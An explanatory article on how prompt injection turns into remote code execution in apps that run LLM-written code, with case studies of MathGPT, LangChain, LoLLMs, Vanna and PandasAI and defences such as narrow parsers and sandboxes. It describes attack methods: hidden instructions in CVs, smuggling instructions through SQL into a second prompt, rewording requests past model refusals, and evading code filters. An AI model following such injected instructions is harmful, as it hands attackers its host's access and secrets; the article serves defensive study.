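# Remote code execution attacks on systems that run LLM-generated code

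## What remote code execution and prompt injection are, and how they combine

In a remote code execution (RCE) attack, someone remotely runs code of their choice on a machine they do not control. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Attackers have used RCE since at least the 1980s, while the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022.

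Remote code execution and prompt injection combine in applications that run code, database queries or system commands written by a large language model (LLM). Some of these applications are simple, such as a website that answers mathematics questions by having a model write a short program. Others are agents, which are LLMs that can call tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a shell (the program that carries out typed commands). A coding agent reads, writes and runs software on a developer's computer or a build server. In any of these systems, a person who controls the text that the model reads may also control what the machine executes.

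### Remote code execution

Programs routinely take in search terms, login names, uploaded pictures and other data from strangers. RCE becomes possible when a flaw lets some of that data run as code. A place in a program where text runs as code is called an execution sink. Some sinks are accidental, but programmers include others on purpose. For example, Python's `eval` and `exec` functions run whatever string the program passes them, and a shell call sends a line of text to the operating system as a command.

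An accidental flaw that allowed remote code execution helped a worm, or self-copying program, reach thousands of machines on the early Internet, starting on 2 November 1988. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, traced one of its routes to fingerd, a small service that answered requests for information about a computer's users. The service set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request but never checked whether the request fitted. The worm sent one that was too long. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address from which the processor would take its next instruction, so the processor ran instructions contained in the request. The request gave the worm an open shell on VAX computers but only crashed the service on Sun machines, because the worm's author had not adapted it to them.

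The term "remote code execution" was in use by October 2003, when Microsoft (2003) listed it as the impact of six of that month's seven security bulletins.

A recent flaw in React, a library for building web pages, could let an attacker run code on a server by sending it a specially built message. React's Server Components feature runs part of a page's program on the server instead of in the visitor's browser. The browser sends a structured message, and the server unpacks it and calls the function it specifies. Affected versions did not check these messages properly. React (2025) disclosed the flaw on 3 December 2025, four days after the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it, and published corrected versions the same day. Its public vulnerability identifier (CVE) is CVE-2025-55182, and its severity score (CVSS) is 10.0, the maximum.

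Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) describes public exploits that worked almost 100% of the time. They needed only one web request and no login, and they worked against default settings, so a site could be vulnerable even if its developers had made no mistakes. Microsoft detected exploitation from 5 December and found several hundred compromised machines. Much of the successful activity came from security teams testing their own organisations, but criminals also used the flaw.

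The React flaw lay on what security engineers call a trust boundary, the line between input that may be hostile and the parts of a system that act on input without checking it. The code that unpacked the message handled outside input as though it had come from inside the system.

### Prompt injection

A developer who builds on a language model usually writes some instructions, has the program attach text from the user or another source, and sends the combined string to the model as its prompt. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that the attached text could override the developer's instructions in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. His prompt asked for a translation from English to French, but the passage to be translated contained an instruction to drop the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the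 passage might contain tricks. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which argued that this was a security exploit because people were already building products by joining strings in this way.

Goodside's demonstration was a direct injection, in which the attacker types the text into the system. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; last revised January 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), gives a similar example. A manufacturer has told its chatbot to write only harmless text that the chatbot judges to be correct. A user asks for an article saying scientific studies show that domestic cats are dogs, and the chatbot refuses. The user then repeats the request with a line that cancels the earlier rules, and the chatbot writes the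 article.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a file, page or message that the model reads while working for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter gives the CV to the model. A person checking the CV may not notice the instruction. Alt and colleagues mention hiding instructions in white text on a white background, in special characters that software processes but does not display, and in a single frame of a video.

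Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents, because an agent working with web pages, emails or other people's code reads a lot of text that its user didn't write and may never look at.

Whether an injection succeeds depends partly on the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested five attack scenarios on seven models, using an application whose model could send web requests from the server, and found that susceptibility varied substantially. The attacks tried to make the server contact addresses it should not, so the results don't include a success rate for RCE. They are still relevant because RCE through prompt injection also requires the model to follow the injected instructions. Because an injection may not work on a given model, David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and advises defenders to watch for failed tool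 calls as an early sign of an attack.

| | Remote code execution | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker targets | Software that runs outside input as code | A language model that reads outside text along with its instructions |
| What the payload is made of | Code, or data in a form that makes a program run code | Ordinary language, sometimes hidden or encoded |
| Does it work every time? | Often, against the same software version and settings | No. Success varies with the model and the wording |
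| What a fix looks like | A patch that removes the flaw | Measures that make success rarer or less harmful; no complete fix exists |
| What the attacker gains | The access of the program that runs the code | Influence over the model's output and over any tools it can call |

### How the two relate

Many prompt injections, such as the article about cats, run no code. In another of the BSI's examples, the maker of a paid mobile game plants a recommendation for it in the middle of a 20-page datasheet on a gaming forum. Teenagers who ask a model to search the forum then read that the game is exciting and cheap, although free alternatives exist. Such injections do harm when a person believes the output. If the model has tools, an injection can do more damage, still without running any of the attacker's code. Alt and colleagues describe a model that emails the victim's chat history from the victim's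 own inbox, using only the email program's normal functions.

RCE does not require a model. React2Shell works on servers that have nothing to do with AI, and many flaws in AI products don't depend on a model's output either. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, cite one in Transformers, a popular software library for language models, where loading a malicious model file could run an attacker's code before any model generates output. They use the term LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability only for a software flaw that an attacker can exploit solely through something the model outputs or decides. Of the 2,888 vulnerability records they collected, 41 fit that definition.

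In a combined attack, prompt injection delivers the attack and an execution sink turns it into RCE. In a typical exploit, hostile input passes through a program's logic until it reaches a sensitive operation. Ma and colleagues ask where a model can enter that chain. The model may write code or a query that the program then runs. It may choose a tool that can do harm, or fill in that tool's arguments. Or its output may pass to other software that interprets or displays it unsafely.

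To run code through prompt injection, an attacker needs both an injection and a sink that the injection can reach. Without a sink, the injection yields only text or misused tools. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who studied how injections reach older kinds of web flaw, conclude that the model usually doesn't create the underlying weakness but carries the attacker's influence to a component that accepts model output without checking it. A conventional attacker has to get code past the checks on incoming input, whereas here the attacker can send a request in plain English and the model generates the code after those checks.

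### A mathematics app, step by step

The BSI guide illustrates the combination with a web application that solves mathematical problems. For an honest user it works like this:

1. Input: the user types a problem in ordinary language, for example how many seconds there are in a leap year.
2. Prompt: the application passes the problem to a language model, typically with an instruction to write Python code that solves it.
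3. Generated code: the model returns a line such as `print(366 * 24 * 60 * 60)`.
4. Execution: the application runs that line on its server.
5. Result: the user sees 31622400.

Having the model write code is a reasonable design because language models make mistakes in long calculations. The model only has to set the problem up, and Python does the calculation reliably.

An attacker goes through the same five steps. The text in the input field now steers the model towards a program that has nothing to do with mathematics. As a harmless stand-in, suppose the model returns this:

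```python
from datetime import date
print(date.today())
```

The application runs the two lines and shows today's date. The date is useless to an attacker, but its appearance on the page proves that the visitor, not the developer, decided what the server would run. Alt and colleagues name more serious programs the visitor could run instead, such as one that encrypts a connected database or one that sends its contents to the attacker.

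The model wrote Python, as the developer intended, and the Python interpreter ran it correctly. Neither had a bug like fingerd's missing length check. The developer's mistake was to treat the visitor's question as outside input but the model's answer as the application's own code, even though an attacker can shape the answer through the question. A safer design treats generated code as if the visitor had written it and runs it, if at all, in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. Some risk remains even then, since the BSI guide lists breaking out of a sandbox among the possible consequences of such attacks.

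In the BSI's version, the attacker is the user, so the injection is direct. If the application also accepted worksheets as uploaded files, an attacker could put the text in a worksheet and wait for a student to submit it. Steps 2 to 5 would stay the same, but the request would come from an innocent student's account.

### Why SQL injection has a fix that prompt injection lacks

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. A careless program builds a command by gluing a visitor's text into it:

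```python
query = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for a customer called Smith. It breaks for O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database treats the remaining letters as part of the command. That causes only an error, but an attacker can choose the characters so that the remainder forms a valid command of its own.

The remedy is a parameterized query, which keeps the command and the value apart:

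```python
query = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
cursor.execute(query, [name])
```

The question mark holds a place for the name, and the database treats whatever replaces it as a value, no matter which characters it contains, so the programmer does not have to foresee any particular attack. David C points out that good remedies for related flaws also separate data from instructions. Processor designers, for example, have added ways to mark areas of memory as data, so that the processor won't run any code that an overlong request writes there.

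A language model has no equivalent of the question mark placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions in a SQL query. It receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both part of that sequence. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the untrusted text, and AI companies can train models to prioritise the developer's instructions. Both make a successful injection less likely but not impossible, because the model has only learned to approximate the distinction between instructions and data, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

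In his 2022 post, Willison hoped for an interface that would prevent prompt injection by taking instructions and data as separate parameters. He then learned that one version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, but text in the data field could still override the instructions. Goodside proposed wrapping untrusted text in quotation marks in a strict format, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon found an input that appeared to defeat this. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling parameterized prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the language model architectures of the time.

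David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it leads experienced engineers to expect a cure. He prefers the older concept of a confused deputy, a component that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the chance and impact of an attack, and considering doing without a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His view is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, and he writes only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper remedy. Nothing in the four years since Goodside's demonstration has given much reason to doubt this judgement.

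Parameterized queries don't protect a system in which the model writes the database query itself. They keep a value from being run as a command, but here the model writes the whole command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe earlier research on chatbots that turn questions into SQL. A visitor could ask in plain words for the entire table of users, and the model would write a correct query to fetch it. The database can't check whether the person who asked was allowed to see the table. The same problem applies to the Python that the model writes in the mathematics app.

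The chatbot attack was so damaging because the application's database account could read every table and run any type of command. If the account had been able to read only the tables the chatbot needed, the database would have rejected the query, however persuasive the visitor was. Giving a program only the access its task requires is known as the principle of least privilege.

Developers often use a blocklist, which forbids named operations and permits the rest. David C warns against blocklists of suspicious phrases in particular, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. An allowlist, which permits only named operations, is safer because it forbids any operation its author didn't think of, but it also restricts what honest users can do.

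### What an attacker can do after execution

David C's rule of thumb is that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. If the tool is a calendar, the damage has a natural limit. If it is a Python interpreter or a shell, the attacker can do whatever the program running the code has permission to do. From this point on it matters little whether the code arrived through a malformed web request or through a model, so the React2Shell attacks are a fair guide to what may follow. Microsoft's account of them and the BSI's example include the following:

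- Reading credentials. Attackers searched infected servers for passwords and access keys, among them identity tokens for the large cloud services and keys for OpenAI's models.
- Altering or stealing data. The hostile code in the BSI's example encrypts a database or copies out its contents.
- Staying on the machine. Attackers created new user accounts, installed remote-management software and added their own keys to the list that the server accepts for logging in, so that they could come back after the owner had repaired the original flaw.
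- Moving to other systems. A stolen cloud token can open further machines and databases that never had the flaw.

Most of the criminal payloads that Microsoft saw mined cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. Some of the vulnerable applications ran inside containers, which isolate a program from the rest of its computer. In those cases, the harm to the underlying machine depended on how strictly the owner had configured the container.

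An attack can affect more people when the machine belongs to a software developer. Many projects use a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish software when its repository changes. Those jobs often hold the credentials for releasing new versions. An attacker who runs code in the pipeline or steals the credentials can mount a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or updates they already trust.

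A language model can also contribute to a supply-chain attack without any prompt injection. Alt and colleagues describe an attacker who asks a model to recommend software packages for common programming problems and looks for recommended packages that don't exist. The attacker then publishes a malicious package under one of those names. A developer with the same problem later asks the same model, gets the same name, finds that the package exists, and installs it.

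## Calculator apps that ran the model's Python: MathGPT, LangChain and LoLLMs

The mathematics app in the BSI guide closely resembles MathGPT, a public website from early 2023 that ran Python written by GPT-3 and displayed both the code and the answer. As in the guide's example, the user was the attacker, and the app executed the model's output with no checks in between.

### MathGPT

Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tested the site on 28 January 2023. The US research organisation MITRE gives the fullest account in a case study in *ATLAS* (2020), its regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, not an incident.

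MathGPT showed its code beside each answer, and after some experimenting Stumpp suspected that it ran whatever GPT-3 wrote. Stumpp confirmed this by asking for a program that only printed a greeting, then had GPT-3 write code that displayed the server's environment variables, named settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often store passwords and keys there to keep them out of the source code. MathGPT's variables included its API key, the credential that let the app use GPT-3 at its owner's expense. MITRE notes that a thief could have used up the app's GPT-3 budget and run up further costs.

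Stumpp also got GPT-3 to write an infinite loop. When the server ran it, the site stopped responding until the server restarted. The site needed a limit on how long the code could run. Restricting what the code could reach would not have helped, because the loop read no secrets and contacted no other machine.

Stumpp reported the problem to the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the service that hosted it. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the teams filtered certain prompts and replaced the key. The stolen key then stopped working, but the new one would have been just as exposed if generated code could still read the environment variables. A prompt filter is a blocklist, so a reworded request might still get past it. Learn Prompting's *Code injection*, a tutorial that uses MathGPT as its example, reports that the site has since been secured.

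Stumpp described the discovery in a short post without naming the site, and Willison (2023) quoted it on 3 February. Stumpp also warned about every program that directly executes any part of GPT-3's answer.

### LangChain's LLMMathChain

LangChain is a library of ready-made components for building applications on language models. Like MathGPT, its LLMMathChain component prompted the model for Python that would answer a question, then ran the reply with `exec`. APromptRiskDB's *LLMSmith* lists LangChain among 11 frameworks examined in a study of RCE flaws.

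A flaw in a website affects that site, while a flaw in a library affects every application that uses the faulty part. It is also easier to overlook. In the example in LangChain's *LLMMathChain*, the reference page for this component, a developer needs one line to connect it to a model:

```python
llm_math = LLMMathChain.from_llm(OpenAI())
```

Nothing in that line suggests that a stranger's question may end up as running code.

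MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374*, published on 5 April 2023, covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10 because the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, and needs neither a login nor any action by another user. The score fits a public website like MathGPT, but an application that only its owner can reach would be in much less danger. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in February 2025.

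Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, lists LangChain 0.0.142 as the version with the fix. LangChain replaced `exec` with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, which are all a calculator needs. But numexpr's `evaluate` function passed its input to `eval` without checking it, as Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains, so the change moved the execution sink into another library.

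GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) dates the resulting advisory to 1 September 2023 and lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version. That version made numexpr an optional extra. The developers of numexpr added another blocklist in numexpr 2.8.5, which rejects expressions containing certain characters.

LangChain then repeated the mistake in another component, LLMSymbolicMathChain, which it introduced on 5 October 2023 to handle algebra with the SymPy library. The SymPy function that reads expressions also uses `eval`, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026) lists the component as open to arbitrary code execution. A developer can't tell from a function's name or purpose whether it is safe for hostile input, so someone has to check what it does with the text.

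### How LangChain runs code now

LangChain no longer has the `exec` flaw. It deprecated LLMMathChain in version 0.2.13 and at first planned to remove it in version 1.0. It now keeps the component in a separate package for older code and plans to remove it in version 2.0.0. LangChain recommends giving an agent a calculator tool instead. Its example still uses numexpr, but the only outside variables numexpr can access are the constants pi and e. The model sends the tool an expression such as `551368 / 82` and gets back 6724.0.

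LangChain now offers sandboxes, separate from the developer's machine, for agents that need to run real programs. LangChain's *Sandboxes* warns that these do not stop injection. An attacker who controls part of what the agent reads can still make it run commands, read files and send out data from inside the sandbox. It therefore tells developers never to put secrets there, even short-lived ones. LangChain's *deepagents v0.4*, a release note for its agent toolkit, recommends running the agent on the developer's server and having it use the sandbox as a remote tool, so that API keys stay outside the sandbox.

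This arrangement prevents the worst part of the MathGPT attack. A visitor could still get the model to write code that prints every environment variable, but the code would run in a sandbox with no key in it.

### LoLLMs and its restricted eval

Some developers keep `eval` but try to take away everything dangerous that it could reach. LoLLMs, a program that offers one interface to many language models, had a calculator of this kind. Reiner (2024), in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, traced a question's path through it for the security company CyberArk:

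1. LoLLMs gives the model a list of functions it may use, including `calculate`, and a format for requesting them. A request is a block of JSON, a common text format for structured data, containing the function's name and its inputs.
2. The user asks something that requires arithmetic.
3. The model replies with a JSON block that names `calculate` and contains the expression.
4. LoLLMs searches the reply for such blocks, looks up the function and calls it with the inputs that the model supplied.
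5. `calculate` passes the expression to `eval`, and the model uses the result to write an answer for the user.

The restriction was in the last step. In slightly shortened form, the code was:

```python
allowed_names = {k: v for k, v in math.__dict__.items()
                 if not k.startswith("__")}
result = eval(expression, {"__builtins__": None}, allowed_names)
```

The first statement collects the contents of Python's `math` module, such as its square root and logarithm functions, and leaves out the module's internal entries. The second evaluates the expression with only those names available. It also disables Python's built-in functions, including those that open files and load other modules, so an expression that called one of them directly by name would fail.

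Reiner knew how to bypass the restriction but first had to get the model to output a calculator call containing the expression. OpenAI's model did not call the calculator when Reiner submitted the hostile expression as a sum, and it refused a plain request to print the JSON block. It printed the block after a third request presented this as harmless help. LoLLMs then ran the expression, because it accepted any correctly structured block that was labelled as a function call, labelled as JSON or unlabelled. It could not distinguish a call the model was making from one the model was only displaying.

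The two refusals helped but gave LoLLMs little security, because LoLLMs works with many models and, as Reiner points out, the trick an attacker needs depends on the model. A user who switched to a less cautious model would have lost that protection even if the calculator stayed the same.

The LoLLMs flaw is CVE-2024-6982. NIST's *CVE-2024-6982 Detail* (2025) lists version 9.8 as affected and version 9.10 as fixed. *CVE-2024-6982* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.4 (high).

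### Why Python is hard to restrict from inside

The LoLLMs restriction looks like an allowlist, since it permits the contents of `math` and nothing else. However, it controls only which names an expression can use, and Python code can do a great deal without names. A harmless example is:

```python
(366).bit_length()
```

This returns 9, the number of binary digits in 366. It works in the LoLLMs calculator, even though `bit_length` is not in the `math` module and the built-in functions are disabled, because every Python integer has `bit_length` as a method.

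Every value in Python carries functions and information, including links to other parts of the running program. Some of those links lead, after several steps, to the code that loads modules. Removing a name from the list leaves the object it refers to in place, so an attacker may be able to reach that object by another route. To enforce the restriction, a developer would have to find and close every such route in every version of Python the program might run on. Reiner adds that Python lets code modify itself, and that its powerful built-in functions are difficult to restrict without breaking features that honest users need.

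If the restriction fails, there is also no second barrier, because the expression runs in the same process as the application, with the same memory, files and permissions. A sandbox enforced by the operating system or a separate machine is stronger because code that escapes Python's restrictions still has to get past a barrier that Python does not control.

The history of another LangChain component, PALChain, shows how this goes in practice. PALChain also ran Python written by a model, and LangChain tried to make it safe by checking the code for forbidden operations:

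- The initial fix was for a flaw called CVE-2023-36258. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes how an attacker could bypass it with a kind of import that the check did not prohibit.
- LangChain extended the check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026), an attacker could bypass the new version through other internal features of Python. This flaw scored 9.8.
- The next fix was incomplete too. Snyk's *langchain-experimental@0.0.49 vulnerabilities* lists the remaining problem as access to Python without an opt-in step, which version 0.0.61 of the package corrected.

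The advice eventually changed from blocking particular operations to making developers accept the risk deliberately. PALChain was part of an experimental package. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2026, excludes vulnerability reports about that package because the package is not meant for production use.

Other developers still rely on restrictions of this kind. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* (2026) described an escape from an incomplete `eval` restriction in Langroid, another framework for building agents. The severity score was 10.0.

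### A parser that accepts only arithmetic

A calculator does not need `eval` at all. It needs a parser, a program that reads text according to a fixed set of rules, and those rules can cover arithmetic and nothing more. The following is a small version in Python:

```python
import ast, operator

OPERATIONS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
              ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

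def calculate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        operation = OPERATIONS[type(node.op)]
        return operation(calculate(node.left), calculate(node.right))
    raise ValueError("Not arithmetic")

def answer(text):
    return calculate(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
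```

`ast.parse` only breaks the text down into a tree of numbers, operations and other elements. It does not run the text, despite the word "eval" in the last line. The `calculate` function then works through the tree, returning numbers unchanged and adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two parts it has already worked out. It stops with an error at anything else.

- Accepted: `366 * 24 * 60 * 60` gives 31622400.
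- Rejected: `date.today()` gives an error, because it contains a function call and the rules have no place for one.

The parser rejects `(366).bit_length()` for the same reason. It has an allowlist of operations, whereas LoLLMs had an allowlist of names, so the parser's author did not have to know about `bit_length` or any of the routes through Python's internals.

A usable calculator would also need negative numbers and perhaps a short, fixed list of functions such as square roots. The example leaves out powers because a few stacked exponents can produce a number so large that the server hangs, as MathGPT did. The application should also limit the length of the text, since an extremely long or deeply nested expression can crash Python's parser.

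A parsing library may still be too permissive. The library expr-eval was designed as a safer alternative to JavaScript's `eval`, and more than 250 other packages depend on it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) describes how an attacker could supply their own functions for the library to run. The patch added an allowlist of safe functions and requires developers to register any others explicitly.

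Narrow parsers are useful outside mathematics too. Hair (2024), in *An investigation into code injection vulnerabilities caused by generative AI*, analysed more than 4,000 public Python projects that use language models. A common mistake was to call `eval` on a model's answer to read it as JSON. This is apparently a habit from before 2008, when Python had no built-in JSON parser. Python's `json.loads` function reads the answer without running any code in it.

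None of this prevents prompt injection. A visitor can still get the model to submit the wrong calculation or misreport the result, but in a calculator like this one, that only produces a wrong answer. The drawback is that the app can no longer solve problems that need a real program, such as a simulation or a search through thousands of cases. For applications that need to run such programs, Hair advises running the code in a sandbox and designing the rest of the system as if an attacker can run anything inside it.

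## Data-analysis tools with built-in safeguards: Vanna.AI and PandasAI

People ask data-analysis tools to merge tables, fit trends and draw charts in more combinations than a narrow parser could cover, so some developers have a language model write Python for each request and then execute it. Vanna.AI and PandasAI, two open-source libraries that work this way, had safeguards meant to restrict the model's code. Vanna used prompt instructions to specify what kind of code to write, and PandasAI also inspected the code before running it. Security researchers bypassed both safeguards.

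### From a question to a chart in Vanna

Vanna lets people query a database without knowing SQL. A developer can put it behind a website or a Slack bot, so the person asking the question may be a stranger. In Vanna's original design, a question went through these steps:

1. The user asks, for example, how sales changed from month to month.
2. Vanna adds stored information about the database to the question, and a language model writes an SQL query.
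3. Vanna runs the query and puts the result in a DataFrame, the table format of the Python library pandas.
4. Vanna sends the model a second prompt, containing the question, the query, and the names and types of the columns in the result. The prompt asks for Python code that charts the table with Plotly, a graphics library.
5. Vanna passes the code to `exec` and shows the user the chart.

For the sales question, the model's code might be a single line:

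```python
fig = px.bar(df, x="month", y="sales")
```

Here `df` is the table and `px` is part of Plotly. Charting was on by default, so even applications meant only to answer questions with SQL could execute LLM-generated Python code.

Researchers at the software security company JFrog first looked at Vanna because they expected problems with its SQL. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) recounts their surprise at finding a way to run code through its charts, a flaw identified as CVE-2024-5565.

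An early attempt failed. The researchers told the model that its earlier instructions were a joke and asked it to laugh. It did, but Vanna then sent the reply to the database as a query. The database rejected it as invalid SQL, so the attempt never reached the charting step. An attacker therefore needed a request that produced a valid query and also carried an instruction forward to the second prompt. SQL makes this easy, because a query can return a fixed piece of text without reading any table:

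```sql
SELECT 'hello'
```

The researchers asked for a query of this form, with an instruction about the chart code in place of the greeting. The database accepted the query, and Vanna copied its text into the second prompt. The model followed the instruction and put the researchers' line of Python above the normal chart code. In their demonstration the line listed the files in the current folder. With the date as a harmless stand-in, the result would look like this:

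```python
from datetime import date
print(date.today())
fig = px.bar(df, x="month", y="sales")
```

### Why Vanna's prompt did not prevent misuse

Vanna's second prompt contained instructions to write Python for a Plotly chart, return only code and leave out explanations. The three lines above satisfy all of these instructions. JFrog chose this approach because the attacker only had to get the model to do one extra thing, without overriding the developer's instructions.

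Vanna's prompt did not prohibit the model from reading files or running system commands. A ban might have made the attack harder, but JFrog's demonstration did not test this. Even with a ban, a language model receives the developer's rules through the same channel as other input, and JFrog advises developers not to treat such instructions as an infallible defence.

The layout of the prompt probably made the flaw easier to exploit. Chat models usually receive a system message, meant for the developer's instructions, and a user message. In the code that JFrog published, Vanna put the visitor's question and the SQL query in the system message and its own request for a chart in the user message. AI companies train many models to give the system message priority, so those models were most likely to obey an attacker's words there. Swapping the contents of the two messages would have been sensible,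 but it would not have removed the flaw.

The database rejected the model's laughing reply because it wasn't valid SQL, and this check was a firmer barrier than anything in the prompt, since no wording can get around it. But it only tested whether the query was valid, and a valid query can still contain a sentence addressed to a language model.

### What Vanna's maintainers advised

Natan Nehorai of JFrog and Tong Liu discovered the flaw independently. JFrog's advisory, *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (31 May 2024), gives it a severity score of 8.1. Liu reported it through Huntr, a programme that pays for vulnerability reports. SC Media's *Vanna AI prompt injection vulnerability enables RCE* identifies Liu as a PhD student at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The flaw has two identifiers because Liu's report received its own, CVE-2024-5826.

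JFrog's advisory presents the problem as prompt injection leading to RCE, while *CVE-2024-5826 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, names the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. The second description is more useful to a developer, who can add a sandbox but can't make a model immune to injection.

Vanna's maintainers responded with advice. Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package* (2024) lists no fixed version. Vanna's *Hardening Guide* explains that the default settings are meant for getting a trial version running quickly, and tells developers what to change before they let other people use it. Most of its measures address other risks, and only two would have contained JFrog's attack:

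| Measure | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Add a login system | Reduces the number of people who can try it |
| Use a read-only database account | None, because the hostile query changes nothing in the database |
| Write a stricter check on the SQL | Could block a query that only returns text, but the visitor's question also goes into the second prompt directly |
| Replace the chart generator with one that returns no code | Stops it, because Vanna then draws a default chart without any Python from the model |
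| Run the chart code in a sandbox | The hostile line still runs, but it can reach only what is in the sandbox |

Vanna can generate any SQL statement, so the read-only account is still worth having to prevent a visitor from deleting or altering records. The account has no effect on Python that runs on Vanna's server.

Default charts are the easier of the two effective measures to implement, because a developer can switch to them by overriding one function. But users no longer get charts that the model tailors to their questions.

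### What PandasAI checked before running code

Sinaptik AI's PandasAI answers questions about a table by having a model write Python or SQL. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) describes an early flaw, in versions up to 0.8.0, that let an attacker run code through the prompt. Sinaptik AI responded by trying to restrict what generated code could do. In August 2023, Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting pandasai package* (2023) credited Liu, under the username Lyutoon, with finding a flaw in the function meant to detect escapes from these restrictions.

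OSV's *PYSEC-2026-446* (2026) describes a later flaw, in PandasAI versions up to 1.5.17, that could be exploited without a hostile question. An attacker could put a plain-English description of a program into a table. If an honest analyst then used PandasAI to generate artificial data from that table, the model turned the description into Python and PandasAI ran it.

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, came across PandasAI during a routine evaluation of one of NVIDIA's internal analytics tools. PandasAI already had several layers of checks. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) lists limits on which modules the code could import, protection against jailbreaks (attempts to escape the restrictions) and allowlists. The team bypassed all of them, exposing a flaw, CVE-2024-12366, that affects version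 2.4.3 and earlier.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, published in November 2025, describes the layers that the attack on the analytics tool had to get through. The hostile request first had to get past a prompt that restricted the topics users could raise. The tool then extracted two values from the request, one for the data and one for the plot, and the attacker had to control what it extracted. Next, the model had to write the attacker's code, and that code had to escape PandasAI's restrictions before it could run a command on the machine. Each layer added work for the attacker, but one carefully written request could get through them all.

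The team also tested the code checks on their own by replacing the language model with a few lines of Python that always returned the same hostile program. PandasAI's checks failed to stop the program, which ran in response to an innocent question about sales. Because the test used no language model, the result did not depend on how cautious a particular model was.

### Why filtering generated code fails

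The central weakness was that approved libraries import other libraries. Suppose a checker prohibits the `datetime` module but approves a small module with functions for formatting reports:

```python
# report_tools.py
import datetime

def heading(text):
    return text.title()
```

The model then writes:

```python
import report_tools
print(report_tools.datetime.date.today())
```

The generated program imports only the approved module. But `report_tools` has already imported `datetime`, and Python lets other code use it from there, so the program prints the date. A real data library is much larger and needs to open files and interact with the operating system, so it gives an attacker many more imported modules to try.

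A developer could try to block this route by searching the program for the word `datetime`, but the program could assemble the word from fragments as it runs, so that the complete word never appears in the text. NVIDIA's team hid a forbidden name with an encoding trick of this kind. The team also had the generated code add an entry to one of the allowlists, which worked because the code could modify the list that was supposed to restrict it.

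These tricks all work because a filter checks a program before it runs, but what a Python name refers to can depend on what the program does as it runs. As with the restricted `eval` in LoLLMs, the developer would have to find every route to a dangerous function, and a new version of an approved library may add more. A filter can avoid this problem by accepting only code it can fully analyze, as the arithmetic parser does, but a filter that strict would reject much of the code that makes PandasAI useful.

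The history of the fixes supports this explanation. NVIDIA reported its findings on 27 June 2024, and the maintainers released their first fixes on 16 July. On 20 November the maintainers confirmed that the fixes blocked NVIDIA's original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent an updated one that still worked.

Sinaptik AI then added three security settings: standard, advanced and none. It also introduced an "Advanced Security Agent", which uses a language model to judge whether the code is safe. NVIDIA considers this a useful extra layer that attackers can still bypass. This model may detect tricks that no fixed rule covers, but it is still a language model processing text that an attacker has influenced.

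### Why NVIDIA wants a sandbox, and what it costs

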